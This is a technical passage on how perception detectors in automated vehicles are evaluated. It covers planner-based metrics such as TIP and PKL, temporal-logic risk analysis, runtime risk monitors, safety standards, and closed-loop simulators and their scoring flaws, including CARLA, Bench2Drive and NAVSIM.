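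However, TIP can be large even when regret is close to zero. In one of Li and Yang's scenes, phantom vehicles appear on both sides of the car, but it still drives straight ahead, as it should. PKL is only 0.25, but TIP is −61.7 because the planner treats the car as passing through a tight gap between two vehicles. TIP therefore penalises errors that bring the planner closer to a bad decision, even if the planner doesn't make that decision. This could be a useful warning, since the next error might change the plan, as the third phantom did in Rønnestad and colleagues' intersection scene. But a detector could also get a poor TIP score for errors that never affect the driving, so a developer who wants to know how much harm errors actually do should look at regret as well.

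Both measures depend on the utility function. With utilities of −10 for hitting the cone and −5 for braking, the planner will drive on whenever the chance of a collision is below 50%. That threshold might be tolerable for a cone but not for a child. The mathematics also requires the worst outcome to have a finite utility, so somebody has to decide how many hard stops are as bad as a death. NDS contains arbitrary trade-offs too, but a planner's utility function at least has to produce acceptable driving.

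### Tests at QCraft

Li and Yang worked for QCraft, a self-driving car company, and used its planner, detector and road-test recordings. This made their tests more realistic than many academic ones, but the company had an interest in the results, and outsiders can't easily repeat the tests.

Li and Yang trained a lidar-based detector for 15 epochs, or passes through the training data, and scored each version on recorded scenes. NDS tended to keep improving until the end. TIP and PKL did not improve significantly after the seventh epoch, which suggests that later training mostly fixed errors that didn't matter to the planner. Li and Yang propose that stopping early might even make the car drive better, but they didn't test this by driving with the different versions. Since PKL levelled off too, the result isn't evidence that TIP is better than PKL.

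The results were less striking for three finished detectors, which NDS, PKL and TIP all ranked in the same order. Only the distance-weighted score based on Support Distance Error (SDE) ranked them differently, because it did not penalize the poor speed estimates of a detector that used a single lidar frame.

TIP caught some errors that PKL almost missed. In one scene, the ego vehicle was moving slowly and braking gently behind another car when the detector reported a phantom just ahead. The phantom made the ego vehicle brake abruptly, with a jerk (rate of change of acceleration) of 76 metres per second cubed, when the usual limit for comfort is about 1. TIP was −115, but PKL was only 0.8 because the vehicle was going too slowly for its position to change much.

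Finally, ten drivers compared 258 pairs of scenes containing real perception errors and chose the worse scene in each pair. As in the PKL survey, the pairs were ones on which the metrics disagreed. The drivers sided with TIP over NDS 82% of the time, over the SDE-based score 66% and over PKL 61%. Their opinions about a scene can't show how a car would have driven. TIP's lead over PKL is also modest, and the paper gives no margin of error.

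### Two cars with different braking limits

A score based on a planner's utilities can change when the planner changes. Li and Yang show this with two simulated cars travelling at 14 metres per second (50 kilometres an hour). One is set up for comfort and brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared, so it needs about 30 metres to stop. The other is set up for safety and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs about 20 metres.

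They then removed a stationary obstacle from each car's perception output at various distances ahead. PKL and the SDE-based score were worst when the missed obstacle was nearest. Under TIP, the worst miss for the car with gentler braking was at 30 metres, because that car could just avoid an obstacle it detected there but would hit one at 20 or 25 metres even if it detected it. By the same reasoning, the worst miss for the car with stronger brakes is at around 20 metres.

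An unavoidable collision can still be more or less severe. Braking at 4 metres per second squared from this speed takes 24.5 metres, so the gentler car presumably covers about 5.5 metres before it is braking fully. If the car detected an obstacle at 25 metres, it would hit the obstacle at about 6 metres per second. If it missed the obstacle, it would hit it at nearly 14 metres per second, with about five times the energy. A utility function that ignored impact speed would treat these two outcomes as equal. Uber's rule against hard braking in unavoidable collisions had a similar flaw.

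How much a missed object matters also depends on the planner. Misses behind the car had no effect on TIP with QCraft's planner, which never reverses. When Li and Yang computed TIP with the PKL planner instead, some objects behind the car mattered, because that planner sometimes reverses.

### Whether a metric should depend on the planner

Ivanovic and Pavone argue that a good metric should not depend on a particular planner. Companies use different planners, so a score based on one may be irrelevant to the rest. A planner may also need its input in a certain format, which would favour detectors that produce it. And when a score gets worse, it's hard to tell whether the detector made a serious error or the planner handled a harmless one badly. They also want metrics to be quick to compute, easy to interpret and able to distinguish harmless errors from catastrophic ones.

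Li and Yang reply that dependence on the planner is "not necessarily a drawback". They accept that someone must test the planner thoroughly before using it to judge perception, and that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner. They report that QCraft's planner had driven 100,000 miles on city streets, with a human intervening about once every 111 miles in weekly tests. That is far more testing than the PKL planner had, but humans still had to intervene fairly often, and TIP treats this planner's preferences as correct.

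The two-car example supports Li and Yang. A miss at 20 metres matters more to a car that could have stopped in time, so a metric that scores it the same for both cars must be wrong about at least one. Ivanovic and Pavone's approach doesn't depend on how a planner searches for a path, but it does depend on the six terms they chose and on the habits of the nuScenes drivers. An automated car with different priorities or brakes would have different sensitivities.

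Their concern about comparing detectors is still justified, as Pham and Ho found when they tested PKL and TIP. They imagined a car that can process only a fifth of its images at high resolution, and used each metric to choose the images that would benefit most. They computed both metrics with PKL's planner, using the planner's probabilities as utilities for TIP. The table gives the share of the maximum possible gain that each method achieved, under three measures of gain.

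| Method of choosing images | PKL planner, compared with its own plan from ground truth | PKL planner, compared with the human driver's path | Braking controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| PKL | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| TIP | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Risk-weighted detection errors | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

PKL and TIP did very well when the test used their own planner's output as the standard, which is close to testing them against themselves. They did much worse against the path the human driver took. For the braking controller, TIP was not reliably better than choosing at random, and a measure of detection errors that used no planner did better than either. The test shows that scores from one planner can be nearly useless for another, but it doesn't show that the method is wrong, because a version of TIP computed with the braking controller's own utilities might have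 done well.

The metrics disagree, and so do the results for the two systems. The higher resolution affected both the braking controller's performance and the learned planner's on 79 images. On 40 of them, it helped one and harmed the other, so no single score for those 40 images could be right for both systems.

A company can use its own planner, and a public benchmark could publish scores from several planners and show where they disagree. Either way, regret measures only one decision at a time. Pham and Ho also let a simulated car continue driving for eight seconds after each of 70 such decisions. The effect on its safety matched the single-decision result in 57% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 73%, so this agreement could have been due to chance.

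## From detector error rates to the chance of breaking a safety requirement

A car approaching a pedestrian makes many decisions, each based on new sensor data. Safety depends on whether the car stops in time, and the share of frames in which the detector misses her predicts this poorly.

Suppose two detectors each have a recall of 0.9, so each misses pedestrians 10% of the time, and the car will hit a pedestrian only if its detector misses that person in ten frames in a row. If the first detector's misses occur independently from frame to frame, the probability of ten in a row is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. The second detector always detects nine pedestrians out of ten and never detects the tenth, so the probability is one in ten.

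Real detectors probably fall in between. If a detector misses 10% of frames overall, but has a 90% chance of missing the next frame after each miss, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 4%. Recall and mAP don't measure how misses cluster.

### From a requirement to a probability

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) calculates the probability that a car will meet a safety requirement, given its detector's error rates. In the paper's example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells. Beside cell 57 there is a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise. It must never stop before cell 56.

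They write these requirements in *linear temporal logic*, which adds terms like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. In words, the requirement for pedestrians is:

**always (if there is a pedestrian, the car is either short of cell 56 or stopped in it)**

The calculation has four steps:

1. Build a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the detector gives each label to each kind of object. One invented detector labels a pedestrian correctly 10 times in 15, as another object twice and as nothing three times.
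2. For every position and speed, work out what the car's controller would do in response to each label. In the example, "pedestrian" makes the car brake to stop in cell 56, "other object" makes it slow to one cell per step, and "nothing" makes it speed up.
3. Combine the two into a *Markov chain*, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state.
4. Use a program called a model checker to add up the probabilities of all the journeys that meet the requirement.

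Suppose the car starts at ten cells per step and can change its speed by only one cell per step. It has just enough room to stop for a pedestrian if it slows down at all ten steps. For the first nine, either "pedestrian" or "other object" will do, so each has a probability of 12/15. The last step requires the right label, which has a probability of 10/15. The chance of stopping is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9%. (The paper gives 0.895, but the correct figure is 0.0895.)

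This assumes that the errors at each step are independent. If the detector gave the pedestrian the same label throughout, the car would stop whenever that label was right, which is 67% of the time. Assuming independence makes this detector look more dangerous than it might be, because the car needs an unbroken run of good frames. In the example of ten misses in a row, the same assumption made a detector look far safer, because the car needed only one good frame.

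### Which detector is better

Badithela and colleagues also varied the precision and recall of hypothetical detectors. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when there wasn't one.

The trade-off is easiest to see at one cell per step, when only the last label before cell 56 matters. Under the paper's formulas, a detector with a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.7 would make the car stop for 95% of pedestrians and 20% of other objects. For a detector with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.95, those figures would be 80% and 2%. The first detector is better for meeting the requirement to stop for pedestrians, but worse for meeting the requirement not to stop for other objects. An engineer who knew how often the car would encounter pedestrians and other objects could calculate an overall probability of compliance.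 But that probability would treat hitting a pedestrian and stopping for a bin as equally bad, so choosing between the detectors would still require something like the utilities in TIP.

Which detector is better also depends on the controller. In the 9% example, mistaking a pedestrian for another object did no harm until the last step, because the car slowed down either way. If the controller kept the car at the same speed for other objects, all ten labels would have to be right, and the chance of stopping would fall below 2%. A detector that often confused pedestrians with other objects would be much worse with that controller.

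An early draft of the team's next paper, *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2022), says its experiments show that the choice of a good detector depends significantly on planning and control. But the experiments used only one real detector and one control strategy, and the final version's abstract omits the claim.

### A real detector on nuScenes

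That final version, *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023), makes the confusion matrix more relevant to the planner. If three people are waiting at a crossing, the car should stop whether it detects one of them or all three. The new matrix records whether the detector reported the facts the planner uses, such as "there is a pedestrian", instead of counting each person. The paper also uses a separate matrix for each 10-metre band of distance, because detectors do better at close range.

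The team tested YOLOv3 on front-camera images from 85 nuScenes scenes. Within 10 metres, it detected 31 of 152 pedestrians (20%). It detected at least one pedestrian in 27% of the frames where pedestrians were the only objects in that range.

With this detector, the car had only about a 20% chance of meeting its requirements at the lowest speed limit, and less at higher speeds. Badithela and colleagues attribute this partly to the choice of detector, which used a single camera and was not trained on nuScenes. Using separate matrices for each distance roughly doubled the estimated probability at low speeds, and using the planner's facts raised it further. The researchers describe these estimates as less conservative, but nobody has checked whether they are closer to how a car would behave. One clear advantage of the planner's facts is that they directly measure how often the detector misses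 a whole group, while the older matrix counts each person in the group as an independent chance of detection.

The team also generated random confusion matrices and found that the probability of compliance came close to 1 when the detector recognised more than 99% of pedestrians. Even at a probability of 0.99, a car would mishandle one encounter in a hundred, far too many for public roads.

In its current form, the method can't count false detections, because Badithela and colleagues ignore any detection that doesn't match a labelled object. Their matrix therefore shows no false detections in 2,722 frames with nothing nearby. We can't tell from these results how often the car would stop for nothing, although one of the requirements forbids such stops.

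It is also easy to write the requirement incorrectly. The 2021 formula covers cell 56 and every cell beyond it, but the formula printed in 2023 covers only the last cell before the crossing. A car moving several cells per step could jump over that cell, drive past the pedestrian and still satisfy the 2023 formula.

The model of driving is very coarse. The pedestrian never moves, the car is given the location of the crossing in advance, and the controller responds only to the latest frame because there is no tracking. Uber's crash in Tempe involved a moving pedestrian and a lost tracking history, so this model couldn't represent it. Badithela and colleagues plan to add moving objects and tracking, but a more detailed model needs error rates for more situations. Even in this simple example, only 20 frames had both a pedestrian and another object within 10 metres. Computing power is unlikely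 to be the main obstacle, since model checkers can handle billions of states.

### Error rates that change with the conditions

A detector's error rate also depends on the weather, the light and the place. Badithela and colleagues note that perception can perform very differently in seemingly similar conditions, such as when the sun is at a different angle. An average error rate can therefore hide most of the risk.

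For example, suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrian frames in ordinary light and 50% when the sun is low, which is 5% of the time. Its average miss rate is about 3.5%. If five misses in a row cause a crash and misses are independent within each condition, the average rate gives a crash in about one in 20 million encounters. But the chance of five misses in a row in low sun is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and the sun is low 5% of the time, so the true figure is about one in 640.

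The solution is to calculate the risk separately for each condition and then average the risks. Someone must first identify the bad conditions, which are often rare, and collect enough data from them. Rates measured in Boston and Singapore, where nuScenes was recorded, may not hold in another city.

### Estimating risk while driving

A car on the road has no ground truth to compare its detections with. It can detect signs of a perception failure, such as a radar detection that the camera doesn't confirm, but braking at every sign would make it unusable. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to judge whether a suspected failure matters to the car's current plan.

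Their proposed monitor first identifies what has probably gone wrong and generates alternative versions of the scene, such as one that includes the object the radar reported. It then predicts many possible futures for both the perceived scene and the alternatives, and gives each future a danger score based on distances and speeds. The result is the *relative scenario risk*:

**relative scenario risk = probability that the alternative scene's danger is above a limit, given that the perceived scene's danger is not**

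The limit depends on the situation. In the setting that worked best, 99% of the perceived scene's futures fall below it. Suppose another car is cutting in sharply, and the detector has slightly underestimated the speed of a distant cyclist. The car makes the scene dangerous with or without that error, so the relative risk is low and the error doesn't trigger an alarm.

The monitor samples the two scenes separately, so the samples don't show how the scenes' dangers vary together. It therefore calculates the lowest relative risk possible under any relationship between them, and raises an alarm if this is above 0.9. For instance, if only 5% of the alternative scene's futures stay below the limit, the relative risk is at least 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.95, before allowing for sampling error.

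Antonante and colleagues tested the risk estimate in 100 hand-designed simulated scenarios with missed objects, phantom objects, wrong speeds and other faults. The car crashed in 24 of them.

| Method | Crashes with an alarm (of 24) | False alarms (of 76) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative scenario risk | 22 | 5 | 0.86 |
| Collision probability | 22 | 57 | 0.43 |
| Worst-case reachability | 23 | 71 | 0.39 |

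The reachability method, which follows Topan and colleagues, assumes that the ego vehicle and the other vehicles will try to collide, so it raised an alarm almost every time. The new method first raised an alarm an average of 4.7 seconds before the crash (median 3 seconds). Each estimate took an average of 0.29 seconds on a desktop computer, and most of that time was spent predicting where everyone would go.

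The paper also includes a mathematical guarantee that allows for sampling error, but the guarantee doesn't seem to cover the best setting. With 1,000 samples per scene, the margin of error is about 0.039, which is too large for the formula to put any upper bound on the 99th percentile. A bound would require about 15,000 samples per scene. The software presumably uses a substitute, such as the highest danger score in the sample.

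A more serious limitation is that the team didn't test the whole monitor. They made the alternative scenes by adding small errors to the ground truth, typically around 20 centimetres in position, so the risk estimate started from scenes very close to the true one. A real monitor would have to generate the alternatives from the car's sensor data, and if every sensor missed a pedestrian, there might be no sign of a failure. The monitor would also do little to prevent needless braking, because a phantom object usually makes the perceived scene more dangerous than the real one.

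### What safety standards require

None of the main standards sets a maximum error rate for detectors. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as when low sun shines into a camera. Manufacturers have to look for the conditions that trigger these hazards, set their own criteria for acceptable risk and provide evidence that the vehicle meets them. Under ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, developers of AI components for road vehicles derive each component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle and justify their training and test data.

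UL 4600, first published in 2020, centers on a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe. The argument must cover perception, but developers choose and defend the performance targets.

The United Nations has taken a similar approach. Its vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and present a safety case for the entire driving task (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). They must also monitor their vehicles after release. The draft rules did not set a single performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The January draft required an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable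 risk and to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

These limits apply to the vehicle's driving as a whole, so the company has to work out how good its detector must be. It could start with a target for the vehicle and work backwards to acceptable error rates, using a method like the one Badithela and colleagues developed. Those rates would be credible only if the company had evidence of how the detector's errors cluster and how they change with conditions.

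The forum also approved a companion regulation under a 1958 treaty that lets countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Officials are also preparing guidance on what evidence manufacturers should provide under both sets of rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that the guidance was still a draft before a September meeting.

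## Putting the detector in a simulated car

In Badithela and colleagues' model, the pedestrian never moves and the car can't track objects. A driving simulator can include moving traffic and all of the car's software, so a tester can install a detector, let the car drive and count the crashes. The count depends on the planner, the simulated world and the scoring rules as well as the detector.

### One cycle of a simulation

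A simulator that can test a detector repeats these steps, often 10 or 20 times per simulated second:

1. Render the camera images and lidar points that the car would record from its current position.
2. Run the detector on them.
3. Update the tracks and predict where each object will go.
4. Run the planner, and convert its trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.
5. Move the car according to a model of its physics.
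6. Move the other road users, who may react to what the car just did.

The next images come from the car's new position, so an error can change the detector's later input. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stopped car 40 metres ahead, and can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared. If the detector finds the stopped car at once, braking at 2.8 is enough. If it misses the car for one second, the gap shrinks to 25 metres and the ego vehicle has to brake at 4.5, which is unpleasant but safe. After a two-second miss, only 10 metres are left, and the ego vehicle hits the car at about 10 metres per second even with full braking. Testing the detector on a recording can't show these different outcomes.

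The one-second miss shows how replanning lets a car recover. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that attacks that deceive a detector in single frames often fail to change what the car does. Tracking and replanning probably explain much of this.

Small errors can also build up. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, describe a planner that drives slightly too slowly. Over four seconds, this might lower its progress score by about 2%. On a longer drive, the car could miss a green light, wait for the next one and run out of time. They suggest this as one reason why short tests and full drives give different results, but they did not measure how often it happens.

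The last step in the cycle matters when the ego vehicle does something the recorded driver did not. If it cuts in front of another car, that car might brake, or swerve into someone else. In a recording, the other car continues along its original path.

### Four kinds of simulator

Simulators differ in where their sensor data comes from, and some have none.

| Kind of simulator | Sensor data | Main limit for testing a detector |
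|---|---|---|
| Game-engine world (CARLA) | Rendered from hand-built 3D models | Looks artificial |
| Replayed traffic (nuPlan) | None | Can't run a detector |
| Rebuilt recording (NeuroNCAP, HUGSIM, AlpaSim) | Rendered from a model fitted to real recordings | Less reliable away from the recorded path |
| Learned generator (DriveArena) | Generated by a neural network | May invent or lose objects |

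CARLA gives the tester the most control. A pedestrian can step out at the same moment in every test, in any weather, and the simulator provides the exact position of every object. But its scenery is built by hand, and *REAP* (2026), a paper on automated parking, notes that the visual difference from real streets makes it hard to transfer software from CARLA to a real car.

nuPlan builds its scenes from recorded driving but gives the planner a list of the true objects instead of images. The other vehicles can either repeat their recorded movements or follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps each vehicle a safe distance behind the one in front. Pedestrians repeat their recorded movements in both modes, according to Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* To study perception in nuPlan, a tester has to add errors to the object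 list.

Simulators that rebuild recorded scenes are meant to combine real scenery with freedom of movement. Many use *Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as a large number of soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. Software can then render the scene from a new position. Because the blobs are explicit objects in space, a tester can also edit the scene, as *Real2Sim* (2026) does. But as the car moves farther from the original path, the recording contains less of the information needed to render the scene. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comfortably Stuck* that HUGSIM also has a scoring problem, because its main score grades the planner's predicted trajectory rather than the path the car ends up driving.

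A learned world model generates the next images from the previous ones and the car's action. It could in principle produce situations that nobody recorded or modelled by hand, but it's hard to establish the ground truth needed to test a detector on them. If a generated cyclist fades out between frames and the detector reports nothing, it's unclear whether the detector missed a cyclist or correctly reported an empty road. Giving the generator a fixed layout of objects helps, but someone still has to check that the images match the layout.

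### Imitating a detector's errors

Rendering images and running a detector on them takes a lot of computing. A *perception error model* avoids both by taking the true list of objects and adding errors that resemble the detector's. Piazzoni and colleagues built one in which the errors in objects' positions and classes depend on the weather, and used it to test a simulated car in city traffic. They later added missed detections and made the errors depend on time.

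Sadeghi and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate a lidar detector. For each real object, the network receives details such as its position, speed, size and how much of it is hidden. It outputs the probability that the detector would find the object and a range of likely position errors. Replacing the detector with this network cut the time per frame, including the simulator's work, from 1.64 to 0.09 seconds on a laptop processor. The speedup would be smaller for a detector running on a graphics card.

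In the CARLA simulator, the test car follows a fast vehicle that suddenly changes lanes, revealing a parked car. The table compares the network with the real detector, two simpler error models and ground truth.

| Source of detections | Hardest braking (share of maximum) | Average distance from the real detector's drive |
|---|---|---|
| Real detector | 100% | – |
| Neural network | 100% | 0.4 m |
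| Simple model of misses, exact positions | 52% | 1.6 m |
| Random position and speed errors, no misses | 38% | 4.9 m |
| Ground truth | 9% | 4.9 m |

With ground truth the car slowed gently, but with the real detector it had to brake as hard as it could because the detector missed objects. With only random errors in position and speed, the car stayed within an average of 15 centimetres of the ground-truth drive. A tester who only added noise to the positions would have concluded that this detector was nearly as good as perfect perception.

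In a much longer test on CARLA's standard routes, the car hit other vehicles 60 times with the real detector, 63 times with the network and 23 times with ground truth. The planner, a simple program that follows a fixed path and brakes for obstacles, presumably caused most of those 23 collisions.

The network was less accurate in other ways. With the network, the median time between collisions was 63 seconds, compared with 41 with the real detector, and the car completed 94% of its routes on average, compared with 82%. Street furniture caused the real detector to produce some phantoms that disrupted the planner. The network can't produce phantoms because it only processes real objects. Sadeghi and colleagues note that most perception error models have this limitation. Such models are therefore much better suited to studying missed objects than needless braking.

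The network also has no memory of whether it missed an object in the previous frame. Its misses can still cluster when an object stays hidden, but it can't reproduce the detector's repeated failures on an unusual vehicle if their cause isn't among the network's inputs.

### The Driving Score

CARLA's public leaderboard summarises each drive in a *Driving Score*. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines it as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction:

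**Driving Score = route completion × penalty 1 × penalty 2 × …**

The penalty is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.70 for running a red light. Driving much more slowly than surrounding traffic also carries a penalty of up to 0.70, which the leaderboard can apply after each quarter of the route. The overall score is the average over all routes.

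A car that completes its route but hits one vehicle and gets one full penalty for slow driving scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70, or 42. A car that stops halfway without an infraction scores 50. Entrants noticed that stopping early could raise their scores, and some designed their cars to do it. In March 2025, the CARLA team changed the formula, saying that these entrants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving how their cars drove.

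Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, each infraction adds to a total, and the score is route completion divided by 1 plus that total. Hitting a pedestrian adds 1, hitting a vehicle adds 0.7 and driving too slowly adds up to 0.4.

| Drive | Old formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| Full route, one vehicle collision, one full slow-driving penalty | 42 | 48 |
| Half the route, no infractions | 50 | 50 |
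| Full route, four vehicle collisions | 13 | 26 |
| Half the route, two vehicle collisions | 18 | 21 |

If collisions happen at a steady rate, continuing always raises the score under the new formula, whereas under the old one a car that crashed frequently scored higher by stopping. Stopping can still give a higher score if the car gets through the first half without a collision and the second half is harder, as the first two rows show.

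Both formulas treat all collisions with vehicles alike, whatever the speed. The relative penalties are also debatable. Under the old formula, running two red lights reduced the score slightly more (a multiplier of 0.49) than hitting a pedestrian (0.50).

### Bench2Drive's short routes

Multiplying penalties makes scores on long routes hard to interpret. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of three drives that each complete 90% of a route but score 90, 63 and 44 because they run zero, one and two red lights. The leaderboard's official routes were 7 to 10 kilometres long, and when Jia and colleagues wrote, every entry scored less than 10 out of 100.

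Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA, instead uses 220 routes of about 150 metres. Each route contains one situation, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and there are five routes for each of 44 types of situation. The benchmark groups the results by skill, such as overtaking or emergency braking. This grouping is useful for testing a detector because a late detection matters more in an emergency stop than when giving way to an ambulance. Bench2Drive also reports a *success rate*, the share of routes that the car completes in time without any infraction.

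Researchers mostly use Bench2Drive to compare end-to-end models, single networks that go from sensor data to a trajectory. It can also compare detectors if the planner stays the same, but the differences have to be large. Wang and colleagues report that the same model's Driving Score varies by about 5 points between runs. If 5 points is the standard deviation, reliably distinguishing two detectors whose true scores differ by 3 points would take about 22 runs of each.

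Changes to the rules or the planner can matter more than that. One version of the Bench2Drive score omits the penalty for slow driving and allows more time. Wang and colleagues report that one model, Hydra-NeXt, scored 73.9 under this version and 65.9 under CARLA's rules. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a trained model's score fell from 74.3 to 69.5, with no change to its perception, when its controller chose the fastest of the speeds it rated as safe instead of the median.

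### A car that ignores its sensors

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues at BMW and two universities found that Bench2Drive's software sometimes overrode the steering of the model being tested. Many models output a series of points to drive through, and a controller converts these into steering. Bench2Drive's default controller also calculates the steering angle towards the next point on the official route. If that angle is smaller than the one from the model's points, or the car is far off its intended line, the controller uses the route angle instead. In some situations this happened in more than half of frames.

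When two well-known end-to-end models were retested on ten routes with this feature switched off, UniAD's Driving Score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed (52.4 and 52.5). A car that ignored its sensors and drove at 5 metres per second towards the next route point scored 48.6.

A car with no perception therefore came within five points of both models under the default settings. Ten routes are too few for a precise comparison, but a detector test needs this kind of baseline to show how much of a score of 50 comes from detection.

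The models also received route points at unfamiliar distances. In training, the point was typically 5 metres ahead, but Bench2Drive typically placed it 65 metres ahead for UniAD and 17 for VAD. Correcting this as well raised UniAD's score to 26.1 and VAD's to 59.3, so part of their poor performance came from a mismatch between the training data and the test software.

Better information can make a car drive worse. Distelzweig and colleagues gave several planners perfect predictions of where other road users would go. On nuPlan's standard test, with traffic that reacts to the car, one planner's score fell from 68.2 to 64.0, and another's rose only from 77.7 to 79.0. In one scene, the first planner hit a pedestrian when it had perfect predictions but avoided her when it used its own inaccurate ones. Removing the predictions altogether made all the planners worse, so they did use the information,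 but not very well. The experiment tested prediction rather than detection, but a planner could also make poor use of a better detector's output.

### The comfort score that rewarded standing still

Bench2Drive also has a comfort score, meant to penalise harsh acceleration, braking and turning. The score is the share of one-second segments of a drive in which every measurement stays within limits based on human driving. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that it mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across eight models, its correlation with time spent stationary was 0.97.

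Some of this came from programming mistakes. Bench2Drive took its limits from nuPlan, which records 10 measurements a second, but didn't adjust for CARLA's 20, so it calculated twice the car's actual jerk. It also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates about 57 times too large. Almost any movement therefore counted as uncomfortable, while a stuck car kept adding comfortable seconds.

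The cars driven by UniAD and VAD were stationary almost half the time. These models had the two best comfort scores of the eight models and the two worst Driving Scores. SparseDriveV2, whose car was stationary only 7% of the time, had a comfort score of 8 and a Driving Score of 87.

Fixing the mistakes reduced the correlation to 0.66. It was still substantial because a correct calculation still counts a stationary car as comfortable every second. The team then divided each route by distance instead of time, so that a car gets no credit for standing still, and the correlation fell to 0.06. SparseDriveV2's comfort score rose to 50.

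As Aghajanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge, they designed the new score to remove this correlation, so its disappearance doesn't prove that the score measures comfort. As a separate check, they found that models that drove faster than the surrounding traffic tended to be less comfortable under the new score, as one would expect. With only eight models, this is weak support.

The original error is a warning for anyone evaluating detectors in simulation. If a detector had reported so many phantom objects that the car never moved, it would have received an excellent comfort score.

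### NAVSIM's four seconds

*NAVSIM* (2024) avoids rendering by using only real sensor data. The planner receives a recorded moment, with up to 1.5 seconds of history, and commits to a trajectory for the next four seconds. A simple simulator moves the car along it while everyone else follows their recorded paths. The score is:

**score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12**

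Each term is between 0 and 1. Leaving the road or causing a collision with another road user makes the whole score 0, and hitting a fixed object halves it. The progress term compares how far the car gets with how far a rule-based planner with perfect information gets. If a car drives safely and comfortably but makes 80% of the possible progress, it scores (4 + 5 + 2) ÷ 12, or 0.92.

Scores depend heavily on the choice of scenes. On the full dataset, a car that just kept its speed and heading scored 79%, not far below the human drivers' 91%. The NAVSIM team removed the scenes where this worked, along with those where the human driver scored badly, often because of labelling errors. The same car then scored 22% and the humans 95%. Models have since caught up with the human drivers, and *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a camera-only model that scores 94.6%, so the test has little room left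 to separate the best systems.

Like PKL, NAVSIM doesn't let the car revise its plan after a brief perception error. It also never puts the car in the difficult position its mistake would have created.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) added a second stage to address this in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. Before testing any planner, they use Gaussian splatting to render views from up to about 20 places where the car might be after four seconds. These places are up to 2 metres to either side of the human driver's position, and range from where the car would be after braking hard to where it would be after accelerating strongly. The planner then makes a new four-second plan from each view.

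The second-stage score is a weighted average of these results that strongly favours views close to where the first plan ended. At the default setting, if distances are in metres, a view half a metre from that point gets 29% of the weight of an exact match, and one a metre away gets less than 1%. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by the second, so a car that drifts towards the kerb in the first stage needs to recover from there to score well.

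The two-stage design needs about a sixth as many steps as a full simulation, and the views can run in parallel. Across 83 planners, its scores also followed nuPlan's closed-loop scores more closely than those from a single stage did (R² of 0.8 against 0.7). But nuPlan gave the planners true object lists instead of images. The comparison therefore supports the two-stage design but doesn't test whether a detector would make the same mistakes on rendered views as on real ones.

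### How closely simulation matches the road

The most direct way to check simulated sensors would be to rebuild a recorded scene, render it from the original position and run the same detector on the real and rendered images. The comparison would have to follow individual objects, because overall recall could match even if the detector missed different objects or missed them for different lengths of time.

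Rebuilding scenes from recordings can also filter out the most difficult conditions. Cao and colleagues discarded recordings with water droplets on the lens or strong flare, and later removed scenes that looked poor after reconstruction. This makes the images more reliable, but rain and low sun are among the conditions where a detector is most likely to fail. CARLA can simulate bad weather, though it's hard to know whether its rain affects a detector the way real rain does.

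The choice of detector also matters. Sadeghi and colleagues trained the detector for their long test on both CARLA data and real recordings. This is sensible, since a detector trained only on real streets might fail on CARLA's scenery for reasons that don't matter on the road. But the 60 collisions in that test happened with a detector partly adapted to the simulator, and the car might have crashed more or less often with one trained only on real recordings.

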